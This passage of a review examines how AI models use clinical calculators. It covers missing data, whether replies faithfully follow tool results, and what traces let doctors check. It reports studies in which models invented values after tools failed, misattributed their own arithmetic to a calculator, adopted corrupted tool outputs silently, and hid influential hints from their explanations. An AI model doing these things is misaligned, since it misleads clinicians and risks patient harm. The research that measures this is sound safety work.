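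A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, running on a laptop, also reached 99.8% on the ordinary notes. It missed 17% of the findings that the notes explicitly ruled out, but it labelled them unknown, so the system asked about them. These extra questions take the clinician a little time. Haiku occasionally labelled an undocumented finding as absent, so the system did not ask about it, and this mistake can change the category without anyone noticing.

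The system can also ask the clinician to confirm values the model is unsure about. Asking about decisive values with a confidence below 0.9 took about 18 confirmations in 1,200 cases and caught nine errors. Raising the threshold to 0.99 caught 19 errors but took nearly 1,000 confirmations, which few clinicians would tolerate.

All of these accuracy figures are probably higher than they would be in practice. The notes were cleaner than real ones, and a Claude model wrote them, which seems to have given the Claude reader an advantage of about three points. The differences in safety and in the number of questions are more likely to hold in practice.

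### How often a real note settles the category

Vera Zúñiga also applied the method to 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench, covering five of the calculators. Only 52% of the reports contained enough information to determine the category.

| Calculator | Reports that settle the category (%) | Right category if missing = normal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PERC (ruling out a clot in the lung) | 90 | 94 |
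| Cockcroft-Gault | 88 | 71 |
| CURB-65 | 49 | 82 |
| Wells (likelihood of a clot in the lung) | 19 | 81 |
| HEART | 13 | 22 |
| All | 52 | 69 |

The Wells results show why people assume missing findings are normal. Few reports contain enough information to determine the Wells category, yet assuming that unmentioned findings are absent gives the correct category 81% of the time. Doctors often don't record that a patient isn't coughing up blood. The assumption is a good guess for rare findings, but a bad one for a troponin result that hasn't come back yet. It works very badly for HEART, and *AgentMD* also made errors with that score on real emergency notes by making assumptions about missing information.

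These percentages are rough because the "right" categories come from the benchmark's labels, some of which are wrong. For Cockcroft-Gault, the study's code reproduced only 51% of the labels even with the benchmark's own inputs, because the benchmark has its own rule for which body weight to use. The case reports were also not written for use with a calculator, so a hospital's notes could contain more or less of what a score needs. A clinician at the bedside could supply some of the missing facts, but nobody could answer questions about these old reports.

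Asking questions can't fix every mistake. In about 7% of the reports, the true answer lay outside the bounds, mostly because the model had misread an input. The system then asks the wrong question, or asks none if the misread input seems to determine the category.

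## Does the written answer follow from the calculator's result?

Suppose the model has chosen Cockcroft-Gault, read the 78-year-old woman's data correctly and received 31.4 mL/min from the calculator. Its written reply could still give a different number, put her in the wrong dose band or cite a guideline that doesn't support the advice.

A reply is faithful if it follows from the result or source it claims to rest on. This covers three separate properties:

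- Accurate reporting means that every number, unit and category the reply attributes to the calculator matches what the calculator returned.
- Source support means that the source named for a claim backs that claim.
- Dependence means that the reply would have been different if the calculator had returned a result that called for a different answer.

### How these properties differ

Accurate reporting is the easiest to check, although rounding can introduce errors. If the woman weighed 56.6 kg, her clearance would be 29.6 mL/min. Rounding this to 30 would put her on the other side of the threshold at which the tenofovir dose changes.

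Each claim in the written answer needs a source that supports it. The calculator's result supports the claim that her clearance is about 31, but a recommended dose needs the drug label as its source. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*, split medical answers into individual statements and checked each one against a database of guidelines. They report detecting up to 50% of hallucinations, so many unsupported statements would still get through.

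Dependence means that the calculator's result causes the reply's recommendation. If the result changes from 31.4 to 28.8 and nothing else changes, the recommended dose should change, because the limit of 30 lies between the two values. If the result changes from 31.4 to 33 instead, the dose should stay the same.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document influenced the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved document that agrees. The document supports the answer but didn't influence it, which they call post-rationalization. Some earlier papers use "faithful" to mean only that the source supports the statement, so their figures don't measure whether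 the source influenced it.

A reply based on an outdated weight can have all three properties and still be wrong about the woman. An answer can also be correct without having any basis. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) examined 587 runs in which agents working with patient records had passed a benchmark's grading. In nine of them, the agent rightly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision.

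### Five hard cases

| Case | Accurate reporting | Source support | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calculator returns 31, and the reply gives 31 but advises the dose for under 30 | Number yes, category no | No | Possible |
| The model works out 31 itself and names the calculator | No, because the calculator returned nothing | Yes, from the published formula | No |
| The calculator fails and the model fills in a number | No | No | No |
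| The HEART score is 3, and the reply advises stopping blood pressure tablets | Yes | No | Possible |
| The calculator is wrong, and the model rejects its result and explains why | Yes | Yes, if the reason is sound | No, and rightly so |

In the case of the wrong dose, the model may have misremembered the threshold as 35. Its advice would then depend on the calculator's result, since a result of 36 would change it, but the model would be applying the wrong rule. The advice could still be correct if she has lost enough weight. Similar mismatches occurred in the SCORE2 study, where models chose risk categories that didn't match their own risk estimates.

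If a model works out 31 in its own text but says the number came from the calculator, that statement is false. It does no harm this time, but with another patient the model may forget to multiply by 0.85 for women, and the doctor will trust the wrong number because it seems to come from tested software. Only a trace of the tool calls would show that the model never called the calculator.

A HEART score of 3 supports sending the woman home, but it gives a doctor no information about her blood pressure tablets. Treatment advice often goes beyond its source in this way. In *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025) took answers to 2,972 questions, mostly from physicians, and tested separately whether the source answered the question and whether the answer stayed within the source. Of the answers from System, a service that searches published papers, 44.6% passed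 both tests, compared with 50.1% of answers from a library owned by the researchers' company. One language model did all the judging, so the figures are rough.

Answers are hardest to classify when the calculator itself is wrong. When the faulty steroid program of Zhong and colleagues returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, their system reported 4.89 mg, an answer that was faithful but wrong. A reply of 6.03 mg would have been correct. It would also have been faithful if it explained that the model had rejected the calculator's result, because it would not have claimed to rest on that result, but unfaithful if it presented 6.03 mg as the calculator's output.

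### The counterfactual test

Reading a reply can't establish dependence, because a remembered answer and a calculated one may look identical. A test has to change the result and watch the reply. For the woman's clearance, it would work like this:

1. Run the system normally and save the question, the note, the tool call, the result and the reply.
2. Replace the result of 31.4 with 28.8, which belongs to a different dose band. Leave everything else alone.
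3. Let the same model write the reply again from that point. Do this many times, because its output varies between runs.
4. Compare the replies. If they now give 28.8 and the dose for under 30, they depend on the result. If they still give 31, the number came from somewhere else, such as the model's own arithmetic.
5. Repeat the runs with the original 31.4 to see how often the reply changes by chance.

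If the reply changes in 90 of 100 altered runs and five of 100 unaltered ones, the alteration accounts for about 85 percentage points.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show why the unaltered runs matter. They gave a small model questions, each with five retrieved passages, then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited for that claim and asked again. On one question, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him, but after the edit it cited the plot of a Batman cartoon. On questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved in this way.

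In another version, the researchers put the words into a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The new answers cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 100% without the edit. The rate without the edit was 100% because the researchers had selected passages the model already cited. Wallat and colleagues reported post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations, but they used a different model and counted only answers in which the copied words reappeared, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable.

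In the test above, the note still gives a weight of 60 kg, which contradicts the altered result of 28.8. A model that keeps 31 may have ignored the calculator, or it may have checked the calculation and rightly rejected the result. Changing the weight in the note to 55 kg and rerunning the calculator removes the contradiction, but the model could then reach 28.8 by itself, so a changed reply no longer proves that it used the calculator. A thorough test would therefore alter the result in one run and the weight in another.

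*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes the second approach for systems that match patients to clinical trials. When a system rejects a patient, a language model makes the smallest edits to the chart that would remove the stated reasons. Once the edited chart has been checked, the system runs on it again. If it still rejects the patient, the stated reasons were probably not the full explanation.

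### Cancer trials with the outcome reversed

*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026, JMIR AI) tested whether models follow a text or their memory of it, using 250 randomised cancer trials published in seven major journals between 2005 and 2023. Three models had to answer in one word whether each trial had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to test.

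The models received the title and abstract, only the title, or only the DOI (a string of characters that identifies a paper). In two further conditions, the researchers reversed the reported outcome and changed as little else as possible. One of these also included the real DOI, which might trigger recall of the true result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the altered texts, "correct" means matching the false outcome.

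| Information given | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Title only | 82 | 88 | 79 |
| DOI only | 67 | 63 | 63 |
| Altered title and abstract | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Altered title and abstract, with real DOI | 99 | 97 | 95 |

The models followed the altered text almost every time, so their answers depended on it. Those answers were also wrong about the real trials, which makes this an unusually clear example of answers that are faithful but incorrect.

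The models' memory of the trials may have affected the results slightly. Given only the DOI, the models scored slightly above the 58.4% they would have got by calling every trial positive, possibly because they recognised some trials or picked up patterns in how journals and years appear in the DOI. Adding the real DOI to the altered text lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point for Gemini and Claude. Most of Claude's errors were on trials altered from negative to positive.

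Faithfulness was easy under these conditions because abstracts usually state the outcome outright and a one-word answer can't include unsupported advice. Windisch cautions that models may struggle more when the evidence is incomplete or the contradiction is subtle. A calculator's result is about as explicit as a trial's conclusion, so a model will probably follow it in most cases, including when the result is wrong.

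### Corrupted tool results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 general-purpose models three tools and altered each tool's output to include false content. The adoption rate is how often the false content reached the final answer. The override rate is the same figure for questions the model could answer correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
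|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| A second language model that summarises documents | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code for arithmetic | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The arithmetic test is the most similar to using a clinical calculator. The researchers multiplied or divided each result by a random factor of up to two, and reversed the sign in half the problems. Models adopted about half of the false numbers that kept their sign, even on problems they could solve alone. They adopted fewer of the numbers with a reversed sign, but the higher rate is more relevant here because a wrong creatinine clearance would rarely be negative. Models were also more easily misled on logarithms and powers, which several clinical equations use, than on addition.

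When a model adopts a false result from a tool, its answer is wrong even though it follows from the tool's output. A model therefore needs to tell good results from bad ones, and six models could partly do this. They answered 99.8% of arithmetic problems correctly when the tool worked, and adopted 40.2% of the false results when it didn't.

Across web search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user. Yet when two Qwen models adopted a false number in the arithmetic test, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and often contained the right value. A doctor who saw only the reply would miss this useful information. Instructing models to verify doubtful results reduced the rate at which they adopted false numbers in the arithmetic test from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tool worked.

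*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults into tools that read and update patient records. The tools could return an old value, another patient's data or conflicting sources. Small open models failed in 32% to 68% of these runs, on tasks they could solve when the tools worked. MedGuard, software that runs between the model and the tools, checks details such as patient and date and fetches the data again if necessary. It raised the success rate by 14 to 47 percentage points.

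Instructions to the model were less reliable than these checks. With Qwen3.5-9B, success under faults was 54% without help, 51% with advice on how to recover and 72% with MedGuard. However, several models made more forbidden changes to the record when they used MedGuard.

None of these experiments altered the result of a clinical calculator. The arithmetic test may underestimate the risk, because models can often check a multiplication themselves but would find a score with 30 inputs much harder to check.

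### Changed and invented results

Models also give wrong answers when the tool returns the correct value. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) gave models a code interpreter and a simple arithmetic tool for the 1,100 questions of MedCalc-Bench. They examined the questions on which tools had made a model's answer worse. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 44 of these, and in 13 the tool had returned the correct value but the model submitted a different one. GPT-5.1 did this about four times. Failing to call a tool was a more common problem for GPT-5.1, as it was for many models in *MedMCP-Calc*.

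Thirteen in 1,100 is a low rate, but the count leaves out questions the model also got wrong without tools, so the true number may be higher. The model had also written or set up the calculation itself, so there was more reason to doubt the result than there would be with a validated calculator.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) used a geochemistry simulator to trace how a right result becomes a wrong answer. The simulator wrote each result to a formatted report and, if the agent requested it, to a second file with more digits. When agents had to open the report themselves, the GPT models skipped it 42% to 60% of the time and mostly read the file they had requested. In one question, that file gave an acidity of 2.75065, which rounds to 2.751, but GPT-5.1 cut off the last digits and answered 2.750.

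The researchers reran 11,007 of the agents' simulations to see whether each agent had computed the right value, seen it and answered with it. GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often whether it had to open the report itself or the report appeared directly in the conversation. Once it had seen the right value, however, it answered with it only 82% of the time when it had to open the report, compared with 95% when the report appeared in the conversation. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them to answer from the report raised the figure to 99%. This suggests that a clinical calculator should return one number, already rounded in a way that keeps the patient in the right category.

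When a tool fails, the model may invent a number. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response clearly signalled the failure. Adding one sentence to the instructions, naming a failure state the agent could report, cut these fabrications about tenfold.

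*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also found that the type of fault mattered more than the model. Models reported the failure honestly when a tool refused outright, but invented answers in up to 38% of cases when it returned partial data. A HEART calculator without a troponin result should therefore return an error, because a subtotal of 2 points could lead the model to make up the rest of the score.

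Some recent models handle a missing tool well. In one *AgentAbstain* (2026) task, the instructions required a check with a tool that the researchers had removed. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was missing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to continue, but another agent made up the check without calling any tool.

### Does the stated reasoning match what drove the answer?

A reply often includes a reason for its answer, such as that the dose is lower because the clearance is below 30. That reason may be true of the patient without being why the model gave that answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that reviewers must therefore rate faithfulness separately from correctness.

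In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Removing a single step of the stated reasoning changed the answer only about 10% of the time. This figure may understate how much the answers depend on the stated reasoning, because removing a step that matters may not change the answer if the other steps contain the same information.

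The researchers' other test is harder to dismiss. When they added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half the cases. A doctor who writes "I think she's below 30" could influence a model's answer in the same way, and the explanation might cite only the patient's kidney function.

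In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in exam questions, for example from "acute" to "chronic". In the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed. It is more worrying that the reasoning didn't mention the new detail. Most of these models were small and are now old.

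A model's answer can depend on the reasoning it writes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that on five of six tasks, 74% to 88% of the steps written by OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary for its answer. On the sixth, a medical exam, only 24% were. Models may have memorized many exam answers. If so, their reasoning could matter more for a patient they have never seen.

### What a tool call guarantees

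The case for calling a tool is that its result exists outside the model, so anyone with the trace can compare the reply with it, by hand or with a program. The counterfactual test is also cleaner than a test of stated reasoning, because a researcher can change one number and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged.

This argument holds only for the number, not for the sentences around it, where the model picks the dose band, names a source and recommends a treatment. If the calculator returns 31, a program that looks for "31" in the reply would pass a reply that recommends the dose for results under 30.

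Developers could have software compare 31.4 with the limits on the drug label and insert the number, the band and the matching dose into the reply, marked as calculator output. The model could then not misreport them. It could also no longer silently correct a faulty calculator, as in the steroid example, so it should be able to add an objection beside the fixed result. The doctor would then see both the calculator's 4.89 mg and the model's reason for preferring 6.03 mg.

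## What a clinician can check

When the screen shows a calculator's result of 4.89 mg beside model output that contradicts it, the doctor still has to decide which is right. To do that, the doctor needs both information to check and time to check it.

If a reply gives only the 78-year-old woman's creatinine clearance, 31 mL/min, the doctor can't tell which weight went into the formula. A reply that also links to her whole record and to the 1976 paper behind Cockcroft-Gault contains everything the doctor needs, but searching through it could take longer than using a calculator by hand. If the reply shows "60 kg, recorded 14 months ago" next to the result, the doctor can see in seconds that the weight is probably out of date.

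Cost also depends on the setting. A display that a doctor can check in a quiet clinic may be useless during a resuscitation.

### What a trace should contain

The example below is one possible trace for the woman's clearance, and it is fuller than the "source" view of Imrie and colleagues. Its dates, quotes and version number are invented.

| Item | Shown for this patient | Mistake it can expose |
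|---|---|---|
| Calculator and version | Cockcroft-Gault with actual body weight, version 1.2 | Wrong equation or weight convention |
| Source study | Cockcroft and Gault, 1976, 249 men | A patient unlike those in the study |
| Age and sex | 78, female, from today's registration data | Data from another patient |
| Weight | 60 kg, 14 months ago, "Wt 60 kg" | Old value or wrong unit |
| Creatinine | 1.4 mg/dL, today, "Creatinine 1.4 mg/dL" | Old value or wrong unit |
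| Inputs left unknown | None | A guessed value |
| Raw result | 31.4 mL/min | A misreported or badly rounded number |
| The model's own sentences | "She is above the limit of 30, so use the dose for 30 to 50." | Advice that the calculator didn't produce |

The date of the weight is the most useful entry here, because she now weighs 55 kg, which gives a clearance of about 29. The calculator's name and version also matter, because the same formula gives 25 if it uses her ideal weight.

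Software could also show how close the result is to a limit. Rearranging the formula shows that, if nothing else changes, her clearance falls below 30 when she weighs less than 57.4 kg or her creatinine is above 1.46 mg/dL. A doctor who sees these figures knows that losing 3 kg is enough to change the dose.

Code can confirm that a quote occurs in the note, as Vera Zúñiga's system does, but not that the model interpreted it correctly. For example, "heart attack at 52" may come from a paragraph about the patient's father. Adding the section heading or the neighbouring sentence would help, but would give the clinician more to read.

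Findings that the model scores as absent are harder to check. If a note never mentions a stroke, the model has nothing to quote, and the doctor has to search the record or ask the patient. Most patients probably have only a few of the 38 items in the Caprini score, so much of its trace would be items scored as absent.

A trace also lists only what the model used. It won't show that the model missed a newer creatinine result unless the software also lists the values that weren't used. It won't reveal a fault in the calculator's code either, so somebody has to test the code beforehand. For example, a doctor who read "Charlson Comorbidity Index, liver disease: yes" would have no reason to suspect that a typo had left the points for liver disease out of the score.

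### A chatbot with inspectable calculators

*An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (Kumar, Seifi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around that kind of testing at the University of Michigan. The paper calls a calculator "verifiable" if people can isolate, inspect and test its code. This is mostly a job for a hospital's technical staff, who can do it once on behalf of all the doctors.

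The team programmed the ten most popular calculators on MDCalc in December 2024, including Cockcroft-Gault and CHA2DS2-VASc. This took eleven programs because one MDCalc page covers both body mass index and body surface area. Each program has a machine-readable description of its purpose, its evidence, and its inputs with their units.

For every message, the system retrieves the best-fitting description and sends it to GPT-4o with the list of eleven tools. The model prompts the user for any missing inputs and then calls a tool. The program runs on the team's own computer, and the model writes a reply in which asterisks mark the calculator's output.

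The asterisks are meant to mark the part of the reply that comes from tested code. But the language model adds them itself, so it could put them around a number it generated, and Kumar and colleagues do not report how often it placed them correctly.

The researchers compared the chatbot with GPT-4o alone in simulated conversations. Two of these, with 50 messages each, contained requests for calculations, one in full sentences and the other in medical shorthand such as "pt" for patient and "HTN" for hypertension. The researchers deliberately left a necessary value out of many messages. They ran each conversation five times and graded the replies by hand. The table gives percentages of messages.

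| | GPT-4o, full sentences | Chatbot, full sentences | GPT-4o, shorthand | Chatbot, shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reply | 61.6 | 86.4 | 62.0 | 79.2 |
| Wrong calculation result | 16.8 | 0 | 18.0 | 2.4 |
| No offer to enter an optional input | 5.2 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 6.8 |

When the chatbot was given text in shorthand, all of its wrong results came from the Wells score for blood clots in the lungs. The program added up the points correctly, but the model had given it wrong inputs. A trace that listed those inputs would have let a doctor catch the mistake.

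The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the five runs repeated the same 50 messages, and no errors in 50 different messages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. In another 2% of the full-sentence messages, the chatbot assumed a value for a required input instead of asking for it. Kumar and colleagues count this as a separate kind of failure, but a doctor can't correct an assumed value without seeing it. The chatbot also failed to name the calculator in 4% of its replies to shorthand messages.

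In two further conversations about the calculators themselves, the chatbot correctly answered every question about their purpose and about technical details such as the software version. GPT-4o alone scored 75.2% on the general questions and 21.0% on the technical ones, but it had no access to the calculators' descriptions, so it could hardly have known the version numbers. The chatbot's answers show that a user can ask such a system what it ran and get an accurate answer.

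The study measured how often the system was right. No clinicians took part, so it doesn't show whether doctors would notice the system's errors. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the chatbot isn't accurate enough for clinical use, but GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might handle shorthand better.

### Checking the sentences one by one

A trace supports the number, but the advice around it needs other evidence. Vladika and colleagues call their method for checking such text atomic fact-checking. An atomic fact is the smallest statement that someone can check by itself. The method has five steps:

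1. A language model answers the question with the help of retrieved guideline passages.
2. The model splits the answer into atomic facts.
3. For each fact, the system retrieves seven passages, and the model labels the fact true or false.
4. The model rewrites any false facts and checks them again, for up to three rounds.
5. The model rewrites the whole answer using the corrected facts.

The reader can then see each statement next to the passage that best matches it, which is much easier to check than a list of references at the end. The answers in the study, mostly about cancer treatment, had a median of seven facts. The system ranked the right passage first for 75% of facts and among the top three for 91.9%. If errors in the top-ranked passage are independent, the system would rank the right passage first for all seven facts in only about 13% of seven-fact answers.

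The experts also tested the method's verdicts. The system flagged 78% of the false facts in the questions used to develop it, but only 47% in a new set and 44% in questions based on real cancer cases. On the last two sets, 100% and 97% of its flags were justified. A doctor should therefore take a flag seriously, but shouldn't assume that an unflagged statement is true. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which applies the method to heart disease, also points out that if people treat the checking model as ground truth, its errors spread unnoticed.

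Rewriting can also make answers worse. Fact-checking improved 12% to 40% of the cancer answers, depending on the set, but made up to 8% of them worse. To know what changed, a doctor would also need to see the original wording.

A clinician could use this method to check the tenofovir limit in the woman's reply against the drug label. Her clearance isn't in any guideline or label, so checking it still requires a trace.

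Baldwin and colleagues use a simpler display, a coloured badge. Green means that the retrieved text answers the question and the reply stays within that text. Yellow means that the reply stays within the text, but the text is only related to the question and doesn't answer it. Everything else is red. A badge takes a second to read, but a language model assigns the colour, and a doctor who doubts it still has to open the source. A randomised trial of 356 clinicians, listed in the research directory OpenTrain, addressed whether showing more of the evidence through atomic fact-checking raises trust.

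### A log of every step

*CardioAgent* (2026) describes a prototype that records the whole process. It connects GPT-4o-mini to 13 tools, which retrieve patient records, calculate scores, check drug interactions and so on, and to a searchable collection of European heart guidelines. Every reply has the same six sections:

- data retrieved from the record
- calculations and scores
- guidelines consulted
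- safety alerts
- the recommendation
- limitations and responsibility

This layout lets a doctor distinguish the retrieved facts from the model's recommendation. In the background, the system logs the tools it used, and a separate analysis reconstructs their order, inputs and results.

On nine invented cases, accuracy was 55.6% for the model alone, 66.7% with cardiology-specific instructions and 100% with the full system. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the developers wrote the tools and the cases, and scored the answers mainly by keywords.

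The log was more informative. In one case, the system correctly warned against combining warfarin and ibuprofen, but the log showed that it had used a general tool for validating recommendations instead of its drug-interaction checker, which made the advice harder to verify. Nobody could have learned this from the reply alone. In another case, the log showed that an answer took 82 seconds because the system had called the guideline search up to six times, without improving the answer much.

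The prototype also compares numbers in the reply with the patient's record. In a small test, it confirmed nine correct values and caught all five that the developers had altered. It would not help the woman who has lost weight, because her record still lists 60 kg and a reply using that figure would match. The developers acknowledge that it also can't assess the advice.

The developers also score each answer's traceability out of 100. An answer gets 25 points for using the patient's record, 25 for consulting guidelines, 20 for using a safety tool, 15 for using at least two tools and 15 for including the responsibility statement. An answer with the wrong dose could get full marks. The developers say the score measures documentation, not correctness, but it also rewards extra steps, which give the doctor more to read. For clinical use, they more sensibly recommend a compact report with the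 patient facts, calculations, guideline passages, safety rules, uncertainties and unresolved conflicts.

### What companies tell their users

Like Mayo Clinic Platform, Doximity has put a language model and calculators in the same product. Its *Ask* (2026), announced in June, lets doctors look up and run calculators inside a chat. Users ask which score applies and "plug in the values". Because the doctor enters the inputs, the model can't misread them from a note, but the doctor has to look them up and type them. Doximity promises an end to "the tab-switching and the second-guessing", although checking a result requires some second-guessing. The announcement doesn't describe a trace or calculator versions.

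OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service that is free for verified US doctors, supports more than 50 calculators, a feature its *Announcements* page dates to December 2024. One suggested request is "Calculate the CHA2DS2-VASc score for", followed by a blank for the patient's details. The company didn't specify in the announcement whether tested code or the language model does the calculation, which a doctor needs to know before deciding what to check.

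In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) began displaying a grade for the quality of the evidence cited in each answer. The grade helps a clinician judge the source study, but strong evidence for CHA2DS2-VASc doesn't show whether the model gave the patient two points for a stroke that never happened. This affects many hospitals, since NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) announced the same month that it would make OpenEvidence available across all its sites in the New York region.

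MDCalc redesigned its website in May 2026 but didn't change its calculators' inputs, outputs or evidence. In *MDCalc, Nipped and Tucked*, the company's account of the redesign, Walker doesn't mention language models but promises a future "trust layer" that covers attribution and provenance. MDCalc also invites other companies to ask about connecting their software to its calculators. If they connect it, a trace could also include the quality ratings that MDCalc announced in 2025.

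Other suppliers provide tools for whatever chatbot a customer already uses. Eka Care, which covers drugs and guidelines used in India, offers calculators to Claude, ChatGPT and other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model fetches the names, types and permitted values of a calculator's inputs, then runs the calculator with validated inputs. A wrong but plausible weight would still pass validation. AMBOSS (2025), a medical reference publisher, has also opened its content to outside models through MCP. According to *AMBOSS MCP Explained*, an article by another company, iatroX, this content includes calculators and scores, and answers can link back to the original pages. With tools like these, the chatbot's developer probably decides how much of the trace a doctor sees.

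### The US rule on independent review

In the United States, verifiability also has legal consequences. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Under the fourth, the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. The FDA, the agency that regulates medical devices, explained how it interprets this in guidance reissued on 29 January 2026. To meet the criterion, it recommends that developers provide:

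- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the required inputs, with plain instructions for obtaining them and requirements for data quality
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

The FDA also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the details most relevant to the decision first and making the rest available as needed. A short trace that a doctor can expand fits this advice.

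The FDA's recommendations overlap with the trace for the kidney example but emphasize validation more. A full account of Cockcroft-Gault would have to tell the doctor that the original study included no women. But the FDA doesn't specifically ask for quotes from the patient's note or a mark separating the calculator's output from the model's text. A calculator-backed answer also depends on the language model that selects the formula and reads the inputs, so describing only the published formula would leave out the more common source of errors.

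The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for an independent review. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions.

FDA officials Faruq and Deoras gave examples in a 2026 webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape active regulation, but the same software fails the fourth criterion if it predicts events in the next 24 hours. Software that uses ECG reports and heart-enzyme results to identify possible heart attacks also fails. The HEART score uses similar information but predicts risk over six weeks, so its status is debatable. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised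 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't clarified when a decision counts as time-critical.

A routine dose adjustment for kidney function is an easier case. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, gives the similar example of software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. The software qualifies partly because the decision isn't urgent and the doctor has the time and training to understand the guidelines behind the list.

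Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but it normally remains a medical device under FDA oversight. The guidance is not binding. Software that meets the fourth criterion makes a review possible, but a doctor can still accept its answer without opening the trace.

The rules for language models may change. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper classifies these devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) broadly supports this approach. Hospitals and doctors' groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because they think developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable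 for generative AI medical devices*). This division of labour is sensible because a doctor can check one patient's weight, but only a developer or a large hospital can measure how often a model misreads weights.

### Is checking quicker than calculating?

A sceptic could object that a proper check repeats the original task. To verify the woman's clearance, the doctor has to open her record, find her weight and creatinine, choose an equation and run it, so reading the chatbot's reply only adds work. A doctor who skips these steps saves time only by relying on an unchecked answer.

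A good trace weakens this objection. If the hospital has tested the code, the doctor doesn't need to repeat the arithmetic. The trace shows her weight and creatinine with their dates, so the doctor only has to judge whether the values are plausible and recent. Confirming two quoted values should take less time than finding them in a long record.

The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Let M be the time a manual calculation takes, w the wait for the chatbot's reply, C the time for a check, and p the share of answers that the doctor rejects and has to work out by hand. The chatbot saves time if:

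w + C + p × M < M

Suppose a manual calculation takes 90 seconds, the chatbot replies in 5 seconds, and the doctor rejects 5% of its answers and recalculates them by hand. To save time on average, the doctor has to check each answer in less than 80.5 seconds, which is easily enough for two quoted values. The chatbot saves less time on scores that depend on absent findings, because the doctor has to search the record for those either way. Software could shorten the check by putting the inputs that might change the decision category at the top.

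Only the 5-second figure is based on a measurement, the 4.8 seconds that the Michigan chatbot took to reply on average. Kumar and colleagues timed only the computer, as their study included no clinicians. The *CardioAgent* paper lists "clinician time saved or added" as something a later study should measure. The claim that checking is quicker is plausible for short equations, but these studies don't test it.

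Checking the text is likely to take longer. Vladika and colleagues limited their evaluation to 175 questions because expert review took so much time, although their experts had a harder task than a doctor who only wants to confirm a dose. Their guideline passages were up to 512 tokens long, or roughly 350 words. Reading one passage for each of seven facts would mean reading about 2,500 words, which takes around ten minutes. Few doctors could do that for every answer. A display that correctly highlighted the relevant sentence in each passage would be much quicker to use.

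A calculator can be useful even when it doesn't save time. Most of the atrial fibrillation patients that Roeschl and colleagues studied had no HAS-BLED score from their doctors. Checking a chatbot's score for such patients would probably take doctors extra time, but it would give them a bleeding-risk estimate that was missing from the record.

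## Whether clinicians say they trust the answer

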